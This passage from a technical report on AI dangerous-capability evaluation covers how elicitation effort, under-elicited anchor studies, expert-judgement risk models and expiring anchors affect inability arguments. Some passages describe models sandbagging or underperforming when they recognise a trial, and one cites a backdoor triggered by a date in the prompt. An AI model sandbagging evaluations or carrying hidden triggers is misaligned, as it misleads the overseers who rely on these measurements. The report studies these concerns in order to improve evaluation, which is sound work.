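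Calibration needs absolute capability levels, not just a ranking. A scaffold that adds half a logit to every model leaves the ranking intact but shifts every predicted anchor result by b/2. Ndzomga advises against using the shortened tests for claims about absolute capability, and Hardy and colleagues similarly warn that reliable rankings don't imply reliable scores. A ranking is enough only for a narrower argument, such as that a new model is weaker than one that has already failed a well-elicited anchor study. Even then, evaluators should compare the two models in more than one scaffold.

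### Six anchor studies

Elicitation practice improves over time, and so do models, so the strongest models in a calibration have often had the best elicitation as well. Suppose six models have benchmark scores of x = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 logits, all from fully elicited runs. The first three had light anchor studies and the last three had full ones, so E_y is 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. The correlation between x and E_y is

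r = 4.5 / √(17.5 × 1.5) = 0.88

where 17.5 and 1.5 are the sums of squared deviations of x and E_y from their means, and 4.5 is the sum of the products of those deviations. The regression then has trouble telling whether the later models did better because they were more capable or because evaluators worked harder on them. The variance inflation factor, 1 / (1 − r²), measures the cost. Here it is 4.4, so the standard error of the slope is √4.4, or 2.1, times what it would be if x and E_y were unrelated.

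If evaluators had instead given full elicitation to the models at x = 1, 2 and 5, the correlation would be 0.10 and the inflation 1.01. The number and cost of the studies would not change. The table assumes that anchor results scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits.

| | Full elicitation at x = 3, 4, 5 | Full elicitation at x = 1, 2, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance inflation | 4.4 | 1.0 |
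| Standard error of the slope | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Standard error of the elicitation effect | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| Standard error of the prediction at x = 6, full elicitation | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Standard error of the prediction at x = 6, light elicitation | 1.28 | 0.53 |

The forecast for the next strong, fully elicited model loses little accuracy. It follows the existing pattern, in which strong models get full elicitation, so errors in the slope and in the elicitation effect largely cancel. These errors no longer cancel when the analyst predicts outside that pattern, as in the last row.

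If the studies are already finished, repeating the strongest model's anchor study with light elicitation would reduce the inflation from 4.4 to 1.4 and roughly halve the standard error of the elicitation effect.

Neither layout measures the elicitation effect well. With six studies and three coefficients, a 95% interval extends 3.2 standard errors on each side, which is 2.7 logits in the first layout and 1.3 in the second. The effects in the scaffold and budget experiments were mostly smaller than that.

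### Borrowing the effect from benchmark runs

Benchmark runs are cheap, so evaluators can measure the effect of elicitation on benchmarks and use the result as a prior for the anchor studies. A prior is an estimate, with a margin of error, made before seeing the anchor results. The regression then combines the prior with the anchor results, giving more weight to the more precise of the two.

Take the bridge run that found a shift of 0.90 logits with a standard error of 0.21. If better elicitation works like extra capability, the matching effect in the anchor study is b × 0.90, and with b = 1 it is 0.90. The prior also needs room for the possibility that the effect differs between the tests. Suppose the analyst allows a standard deviation of 0.5 logits for this, so that the total is √(0.21² + 0.5²) = 0.54. In the first layout, the six anchors might give an estimate of 0.2 with a standard error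 of 0.85. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its squared error gives

c = (0.2/0.85² + 0.90/0.54²) / (1/0.85² + 1/0.54²) = 0.70

with a standard error of 0.46. The standard error of the slope falls from 0.25 to 0.17.

About 70% of the weight now comes from the benchmark, so the result depends heavily on the allowance of 0.5. Checking whether the two estimates agree is a weak test because, given their errors, even a difference of 1.7 logits would only just be statistically significant. The difference here is 0.7 logits. Hardy and colleagues make the general point that a prior can produce an estimate where the data are disconnected but can't supply the missing evidence.

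A better check is to measure the effect on several benchmarks and predict the effect on each from the others. The typical prediction error is a reasonable value for the allowance. Published results suggest that 0.5 may be too small. Apollo Research found a gap between low and high elicitation that was 1.3 logits wider on SWE-bench Verified than on Cybench, and in McFadyen and colleagues' experiments extra tokens helped a lot on some benchmarks and hardly at all on HealthBench. Hardy and colleagues also estimated an 84% probability that success on individual tasks depends more on the scaffold than on the model. Scaffolds often changed which tasks were solved without raising the total, so an effect measured on one set of tasks may not hold on another.

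The prior is most credible when the benchmark and the anchor resemble each other in length, tools and feedback. Capture-the-flag exercises might supply a usable prior for a simulated network attack, but not for a laboratory trial with novices, where the main uncertainty is how well people prompt. For such a trial, evaluators would need benchmark runs with human users.

### Effort that follows apparent capability

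Evaluators have good reason to work hardest on the models that look most dangerous. They add engineers and tokens to the anchor study when a benchmark score is alarming, and run a quick check when it is low. This produces the first layout of the six-anchor example. If the true effect of this effort is 1 logit and nobody records it, the fitted slope is 1.26 instead of 1. For a fully elicited study, the line is then 0.4 logits too high at x = 6, which is a cautious error, and 1.1 logits too low at x = 0.

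The underestimate matters because low-scoring models are the ones evaluators are about to clear. A model may score low on a benchmark because its scaffold suited it badly or because it sandbagged. If it then does badly again in a quick anchor study, the two results appear to confirm each other.

Medical researchers use the term differential verification bias for a similar problem, in which patients get different reference tests depending on their result on the test under study. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that giving the better reference test only to patients with positive results makes the test under study look more accurate than it is. In one study of lung scans for blood clots, only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans got the standard reference test. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* notes that the direction of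 the bias can vary.

Running anchor studies on only some models is less harmful than studying some models better than others. If evaluators test only models with high benchmark scores but test them all equally well, a straight line fitted to those models is still correct on average, though it provides little information about weaker models.

Recording elicitation effort and including it as a covariate corrects the bias if only the benchmark score influenced that effort. Setting the level of effort before anyone sees the score is safer, and choosing it at random is better still.

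### When adjustment makes matters worse

Evaluators often know more about a model than its benchmark score. Suppose there are two models at each benchmark score x = 0, 1 and 2. In each pair, one model is half a logit more capable than its score implies, and the other is half a logit less capable. The true relation is y = −3 + θ, where θ is true capability, and extra elicitation effort has no effect.

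If evaluators have heard from colleagues which models are more capable than they appear, and put more effort into eliciting those, the regression estimates an elicitation effect of 1 logit when the true effect is zero. For a new model at x = 3, it then predicts 62% at full elicitation. Without the covariate, it would predict 50%, which is correct on average.

The error is more dangerous if engineers spend extra weeks on a model because its first anchor attempts failed, and stop early when a model succeeds. The same data then give an effect of −1 logit, as if more work made models worse, and the prediction at full elicitation is 38%. A negative value of c is therefore a sign that effort depended on results, though a positive value doesn't rule this out.

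Adjustment can also make the slope estimate worse when effort was assigned fairly, because estimating another coefficient adds noise. Leaving out E_y biases the slope, but including it reduces the slope's average squared error only if the true effect of E_y is larger than the standard error of its estimate. In the six-anchor example, the effect must exceed 0.85 logits in the first layout and 0.41 in the second. Switching between two similar agent loops would probably have a smaller effect than either. A prior from benchmark runs lowers the threshold, provided that it allows realistically for differences between the tests.

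The regression also assumes that elicitation boosts all models equally, which is wrong if newer models gain more. Suppose three anchored models, from least to most capable, would gain 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 logits. The regression would estimate a gain of about 0.5 for all of them, but the next model might gain 1.1. The usual remedy is to add a separate coefficient for the product of x and E_y, but estimating it would take more anchors than anyone has.

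### Choosing between a covariate, a rerun and a range

Evaluators should rerun a test whenever the models are still available and the cost is small relative to the stakes. Most benchmarks and simulated attacks meet both conditions.

If a rerun is impossible, a covariate is worth using when all of the following hold:

- The record shows how each study elicited its model.
- Weak and strong models both appear under light and full elicitation.
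- The evaluators set the level of effort without reacting to anchor results or private knowledge of the models.
- The expected effect is larger than its standard error, with the help of a prior if there is a good one.

If any of these fails, the analyst should give a range instead of one adjusted figure. The analyst should take the smallest and largest plausible effects from published experiments or the evaluators' own benchmark runs, and report the prediction for each. For example, if the unadjusted prediction is −1.5 logits (18%) and full elicitation might add anything from 0 to 1.5 logits, the range is 18% to 50%. If the safety claim would hold even at 50%, the mismatch doesn't affect the decision. If it would hold at 18% but not at 50%, the existing data are insufficient, and the evaluators need a better-elicited anchor study before they can make the claim.

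## When the anchor studies were under-elicited

Repeating a laboratory trial is expensive, so evaluators sometimes have to judge a new model using anchor studies that they suspect were under-elicited. Such an anchor lowers the predicted result for any given benchmark score, which makes the new model look safer than it is.

### From a weak anchor to a wrong decision

Suppose evaluators accept an inability argument only if the model would succeed in fewer than 10% of anchor attempts under the target conditions. If the true relation is y = −3 + x, a model reaches that limit when it scores 69% on the benchmark. Now suppose every anchor study underestimated success by one logit. The fitted line is then y = −4 + x, which puts the limit at a benchmark score of 86%. The evaluators would wrongly accept the inability argument for models that score between 69% and 86%, although the strongest of these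 would succeed in 23% of attempts. If under-elicitation affected strong models more than weak ones, as in the earlier example with a fitted slope of 0.6, the error also grows with each new generation of models.

More benchmark data can't fix this. The fitted intercept is a − s_y, so the data look the same whether a is −3 and the shortfall is 1, or a is −4 and there is no shortfall. Testing each model on a thousand more tasks would measure x more precisely and narrow the interval around the wrong line. An analyst might report a prediction of 5%, with an interval from 4% to 6%, when the true figure is 13%. Evaluators can estimate the shortfall only by running an anchor study under better conditions, or by assuming a relationship between the anchor and something they have measured elsewhere.

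### Signs that an anchor fell short

The easiest sign of under-elicitation to check for is success that was still rising when the budget ran out, as it was for three of the five models on The Last Ones. The length of a human trial is also a budget. In the cell culture task, Hong and colleagues found that people with model access succeeded about six days earlier than people without it, so the measured benefit depends partly on when the trial stops.

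Another sign is that the model alone beats the people using it. This happened on several of the computer-based biology tests run by Zhang and colleagues, who concluded that participants generally used poor strategies. Only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, partly because it came out halfway through data collection.

Large gains from a little fine-tuning also suggest that the model already had the skill and the original prompts didn't bring it out, because a small set of training examples is unlikely to teach a complex skill. This reasoning is weaker for simple skills. Redwood Research thinks that even GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, could probably learn to misbehave whenever the date "2024" appears in its prompt. The absence of a gain doesn't rule out under-elicitation, because fine-tuning on human demonstrations can miss strategies that suit a model better than a person.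 On one set of machine-learning research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants did.

The most direct evidence of under-elicitation is a later team getting better results from the same model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes such a case, in which GPT-4 Turbo was tested on exploiting buffer overflows, a common type of memory error in software. The model exploited 5% of them in the original test. With a later scaffold called Project Naptime, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several. The increase from 5% to 71% is 3.8 logits, far more than in any of the scaffold experiments on recent models. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that future models may need less help from scaffolds, but they call this very uncertain.

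Evaluators should also check for under-elicitation when a new model does worse than its predecessor. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) discusses such a drop for Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's trials with expert biologists. A model that recognises a trial may underperform in it, so the drop could come from poor elicitation rather than lower capability. Outsiders can't tell which, because only Anthropic runs these expert trials and nobody else can replicate them.

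An anchor study with none of these signs may still have been under-elicited. Barnett and Thiergart argue that no principled method can show whether evaluators have drawn out everything a model can do.

### How large a shortfall would change the answer

Evaluators can often make a decision without knowing the exact shortfall. They need to know whether it is large enough to push the prediction over the limit, and the size at which that happens is

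tipping point = logit(limit) − logit(prediction)

For a prediction of 5% and a limit of 10%, the margin is −2.197 + 2.944, or about 0.75 logits. Any larger shortfall overturns the conclusion that the model is safe.

Suppose the anchor studies used light elicitation, and only the benchmark bridge run measured its effect, finding a shift of 0.90 logits (standard error 0.29). Adding 0.90 to the prediction raises it from 5% to about 11% (range 7% to 19%). The best estimate is over the limit, and there is about a 70% chance that the true shift exceeds 0.75.

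This calculation assumes that the full gain measured on the proxy carries over to the anchor. If less than 83% of it does, the corrected prediction stays below 10% and the answer changes. The share that carries over may be smaller for a laboratory trial, where physical skill also limits success, and larger for a long network attack, where a good scaffold can help the model at every step.

An analyst can allow for this with an extra standard deviation of 0.5 logits, as in the prior for the covariate. That raises the total standard error to 0.58 and widens the range for the corrected prediction to 4–29%. The table applies the same correction to other predictions.

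| Uncorrected prediction | Tipping point (logits) | Corrected prediction | Chance that the true figure exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.40 | 2% | Under 1% |
| 2% | 1.69 | 5% | 8% |
| 5% | 0.75 | 11% | 60% |
| 8% | 0.25 | 18% | 87% |

A prediction of 1% still holds comfortably after the correction, but a prediction of 2% holds only if the evaluators can accept an 8% chance of being wrong. These chances assume that the uncorrected prediction is exact, so a real calculation would also include the error in the fitted line.

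### Realistic attackers and worst-case attackers

There is a good argument for leaving a weak anchor uncorrected. If real attackers would use a chatbot as badly as the trial participants did, the trial does not understate the danger, and adjusting its result upward would exaggerate it. Barnett and Thiergart, who are sceptical of evaluations in general, agree that evaluators of misuse only have to consider what humans can get out of a model, whereas a misaligned model acting on its own might use abilities that nobody has elicited.

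This argument is strongest for claims about typical novices on the day of release. But a few unusually capable people may account for most of the danger. If nine participants in ten have a 2% chance of success and the tenth has a 32% chance, the average is 5%. The model would pass a 10% limit on average success, even though the tenth participant's chance is more than three times that limit.

The success rate in the laboratory trial depends on which participants are counted. Hong and colleagues counted everyone who dropped out as a failure, and found that 68.8% of the people with model access succeeded at cell culture. Among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% succeeded, which is 0.6 logits higher. The second figure may be somewhat inflated, since people whose cells are dying have more reason to quit. It is still a better guide to how a determined attacker would do, because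 such a person wouldn't quit out of frustration.

Some of the trial's other conditions were harder than an attacker's and some were easier, so the trial as a whole was neither a best case nor a worst case. Participants could use the models only during study hours and couldn't email anyone or post questions on a forum. But they had a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts at each task, which a lone attacker would struggle to arrange.

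The argument for realistic elicitation weakens after a model is released, because someone may publish a scaffold that does most of the prompting for the user, as Project Naptime's developers did for vulnerability research. A novice with that tool can get more out of the model than a novice normally would. Redwood Research points out that such improvements could make a model with public weights much more dangerous over time.

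Users also improve with practice. Hong and colleagues limit their conclusion to models from mid-2025 and call for more laboratory testing as models and "user proficiency" evolve. Evaluators therefore shouldn't treat the trial's result as a lasting limit on what novices can do with a model.

The target should depend partly on whether the company can reverse its decision. If it keeps the model on its own servers and retests it regularly, it can reasonably start from realistic elicitation and tighten access when users get better at eliciting the model's capabilities. Once it publishes the weights, it can't take them back, so the target should include the tools and skills attackers are likely to have years later. For harms as severe as a pandemic, even a company that keeps control of its model should report a worst-case figure next to the realistic one, because a single successful attack before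 the next test could be catastrophic.

### Anchors that elicited too much

An anchor can also lie above the target, for example when a study uses well-funded experts to represent a lone amateur. If every anchor result is 0.90 logits too high, the fitted line in the earlier example becomes y = −2.1 + x, and the evaluators put the 10% limit at a benchmark score of 48% instead of 69%. They then raise a false alarm about every model that scores between the two.

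Besides delaying a release, a false alarm may lead a company to block legitimate questions from biologists and network defenders, or to pay for a human trial it doesn't need. After several false alarms, managers may also stop taking the calibration seriously.

Stopping a safe model usually does less harm than clearing a dangerous one. If clearing a dangerous model would be K times as bad as stopping a safe one, evaluators should stop the model whenever the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 1 / (1 + K). With K = 20, that threshold is about 5%. The model with a 2% prediction has an 8% chance of exceeding the limit, so it would fail. With K = 5, the threshold is about 17%, and the same model would pass.

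### Expert judgement in place of anchor studies

The risk-management organisation SaferAI leads a line of work that maps benchmark results to risk without anchor studies, by asking experts what a given result would mean for real attacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, justify relying on experts by the lack of data on actual harm from AI, and note that the nuclear industry also relies on expert estimates. They want to support claims of the form "if a model scores above X, we can be 90% confident that annual damage will exceed $1 billion".

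*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) tried the idea on one step of an attack, in which a criminal group develops malware and installs it on a large company's systems. Forecasters had estimated a 25% chance of success without AI. In a two-hour workshop, cybersecurity experts read descriptions of five Cybench tasks, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and 5½ hours to solve. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success using an AI model that could solve that task but none harder. They put the chance at 30–35% for models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and 40–65% for a model that could solve nearly everything in Cybench. Seven experts completed all the estimates, and the researchers discarded the answers of two who had misread the question.

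Experts were told to assume that the criminals had access to the model's capabilities, through stolen weights or a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past its safeguards), and could use any scaffold. The instructions didn't specify how skilled the criminals were at using the model. Participants asked about this, and also whether the model solved the task once or consistently. One group thought that a capable model would greatly help criminals with limited technical skill. The other gave much lower estimates, partly because using a language model effectively "is a rare skill". The estimates therefore included the disagreement over realistic and worst-case elicitation. The range of 40% to 65% is one logit wide, and an increase of that size would move a prediction of 5% above a limit of 10%.

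Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the method to nine complete scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. For each one they calculate

annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

P(success) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B)

where sᵢ means that the attacker succeeds at step i, and B is the hardest benchmark task the model can solve. Nine experts gave estimates for one ransomware scenario in two rounds, with a discussion in between. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. A simulation then combined the estimates into a distribution of total damage.

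An attack succeeds only if every step does, so errors about elicitation compound across steps. If experts give each of five steps a 60% chance of success, the whole attack has an 8% chance. If they underestimated what attackers could get from the model, and each estimate is half a logit too low as a result, the true chances are 71% per step and 18% for the whole attack.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues also assume that attackers have complete access to the model's dangerous capabilities. They leave out safeguards because determined attackers can still get past them, and suggest multiplying by a probability of access once safeguards improve. This assumption is cautious, but it covers only access, and two groups with the same unrestricted model can still differ by a logit in how well they use it.

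The elicitation of the benchmark runs affects the researchers' choice of B. BountyBench, the study's second benchmark, consists of real software vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards. The researchers ranked 47 of its tasks by difficulty. The best published agent had solved five, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so the researchers treated the agent as able to solve every task up to task 14.

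One result can change this level a lot. If the agent had failed the task ranked 41, the total would have been 72 and the level 11. Only ten of the 47 tasks had estimates, so B would have dropped from task 14 to task 3. If a better scaffold had solved one more task ranked 23 or higher, B would have risen to task 16. The published results counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, but B is supposed to represent a single attempt. Murray, Quarks and colleagues acknowledge that this slightly overstates capability. They also say that the leaderboard lacked newer models, which probably understates it.

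For Cybench, the paper used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved about 20 of the 37 tasks Anthropic ran. The paper assumed the model would have failed the five remaining tasks and called this conservative. That assumption may understate the model's ability, whereas a conservative safety claim should err toward overstating it. In this case, B would have changed only if the model had solved at least four of the five.

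Expert estimates can cover future models and attacks that nobody could ethically stage, but they are hard to verify. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts'. Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The estimates are more useful for finding which step of an attack contributes most to the risk, so that evaluators can spend their budget for anchor studies on that step. The workshop paper recommends uplift studies as a more direct measurement.

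### Choosing a remedy

Redoing the anchor study is the best remedy, because it replaces an assumption about the shortfall with a measurement. Evaluators with limited funds should start with the strongest anchored model, because its result most influences predictions for new models. The new study has to fix whatever made the old one suspect. If success was still rising at the cap, the new study should raise the cap until success levels off. If the model alone outperformed the people using it, the new participants need more training, or a skilled prompter should work with them.

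Barnett and Thiergart argue that the evaluation team has to be better than the attackers it represents. It can gain an advantage by using a version of the model without safety training and by fine-tuning the model for the dangerous task. This advantage disappears if attackers steal the weights, so a safety claim that relies on it also relies on the company's security.

If a new study is too expensive, evaluators can correct the old result with a bridge run, as in the calculation that turned 5% into 11%. As with a prior from benchmark runs, the proxy has to resemble the anchor. The anchored models must also have had similar shortfalls.

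The next choice is a safety margin. Redwood Research accepts imperfect elicitation as long as a margin covers what it missed. With a shortfall of 0.90 logits and a standard error of 0.58, the upper end of the range is 2.03 logits. To stay under the 10% limit even then, evaluators should clear only models with an uncorrected prediction below 1.4%. If the fitted line also has a standard error of 0.4 logits, that cutoff falls to 1.1%.

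Such a low ceiling can be difficult to defend. If ten attempts at a simulated attack all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%. Showing directly that the rate was below 1.4% would take more than 200 failures in a row. With a ceiling that low, the argument would depend almost entirely on extrapolating the line to success rates that no anchor study could have measured.

If evaluators cannot make a prediction they could both defend and act on after applying the margin, the company should withdraw the inability argument. It may still be able to release the model safely, but it has to base its case on safeguards such as filters, monitoring and access limits. The company should also withdraw the argument when the study conditions are too poorly recorded to estimate the shortfall, because a margin chosen without evidence would only hide the problem.

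### When old anchors should expire

A success in an anchor study remains valid as elicitation improves, but a failure may not. A model that took over a simulated network in 2026 had that capability, and better tools can only add to what it can do. A failure shows only that the model couldn't do the task with the tools and skills available at the time. Inability arguments depend on failures, so they need an expiry date.

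The margin can be used to estimate how long the anchor supports the claim. For a prediction of 1%, the tipping point is 2.40 logits. If 2.03 of those logits are set aside for the original shortfall, 0.37 remain to cover improvements in tools and skills since the study. At an assumed rate of 0.1 logits a month, the anchor would support the claim for less than four months after the study.

Evaluators can measure part of the real rate by rerunning the benchmark on an anchored model every few months with the best public scaffold. They subtract any gain since the anchor study from the remaining margin, and the claim expires when the margin reaches zero. This doesn't capture improvements in how people prompt, which evaluators would need to measure through regular tests with human users. Nobody can rerun the benchmark once the anchored model has been retired, so evaluators should set a fixed expiry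 date for the claim in advance.

Some events should end the claim immediately, even if the margin hasn't run out:

- The model's weights leak, or the company publishes them.
- The company starts letting customers fine-tune the model.
- Another team gets a result from an anchored model that exceeds the margin.

Redwood Research's proposal to retest whenever conditions change works only while the model stays secure on the developer's servers. After a leak, a new test can show how dangerous the model has become, but the developer can no longer restrict it.

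Evaluators can keep an expired anchor in the calibration if they bridge it to the new target conditions. Otherwise, they should exclude it from any prediction that supports an inability argument, even if too few points remain to fit a line.
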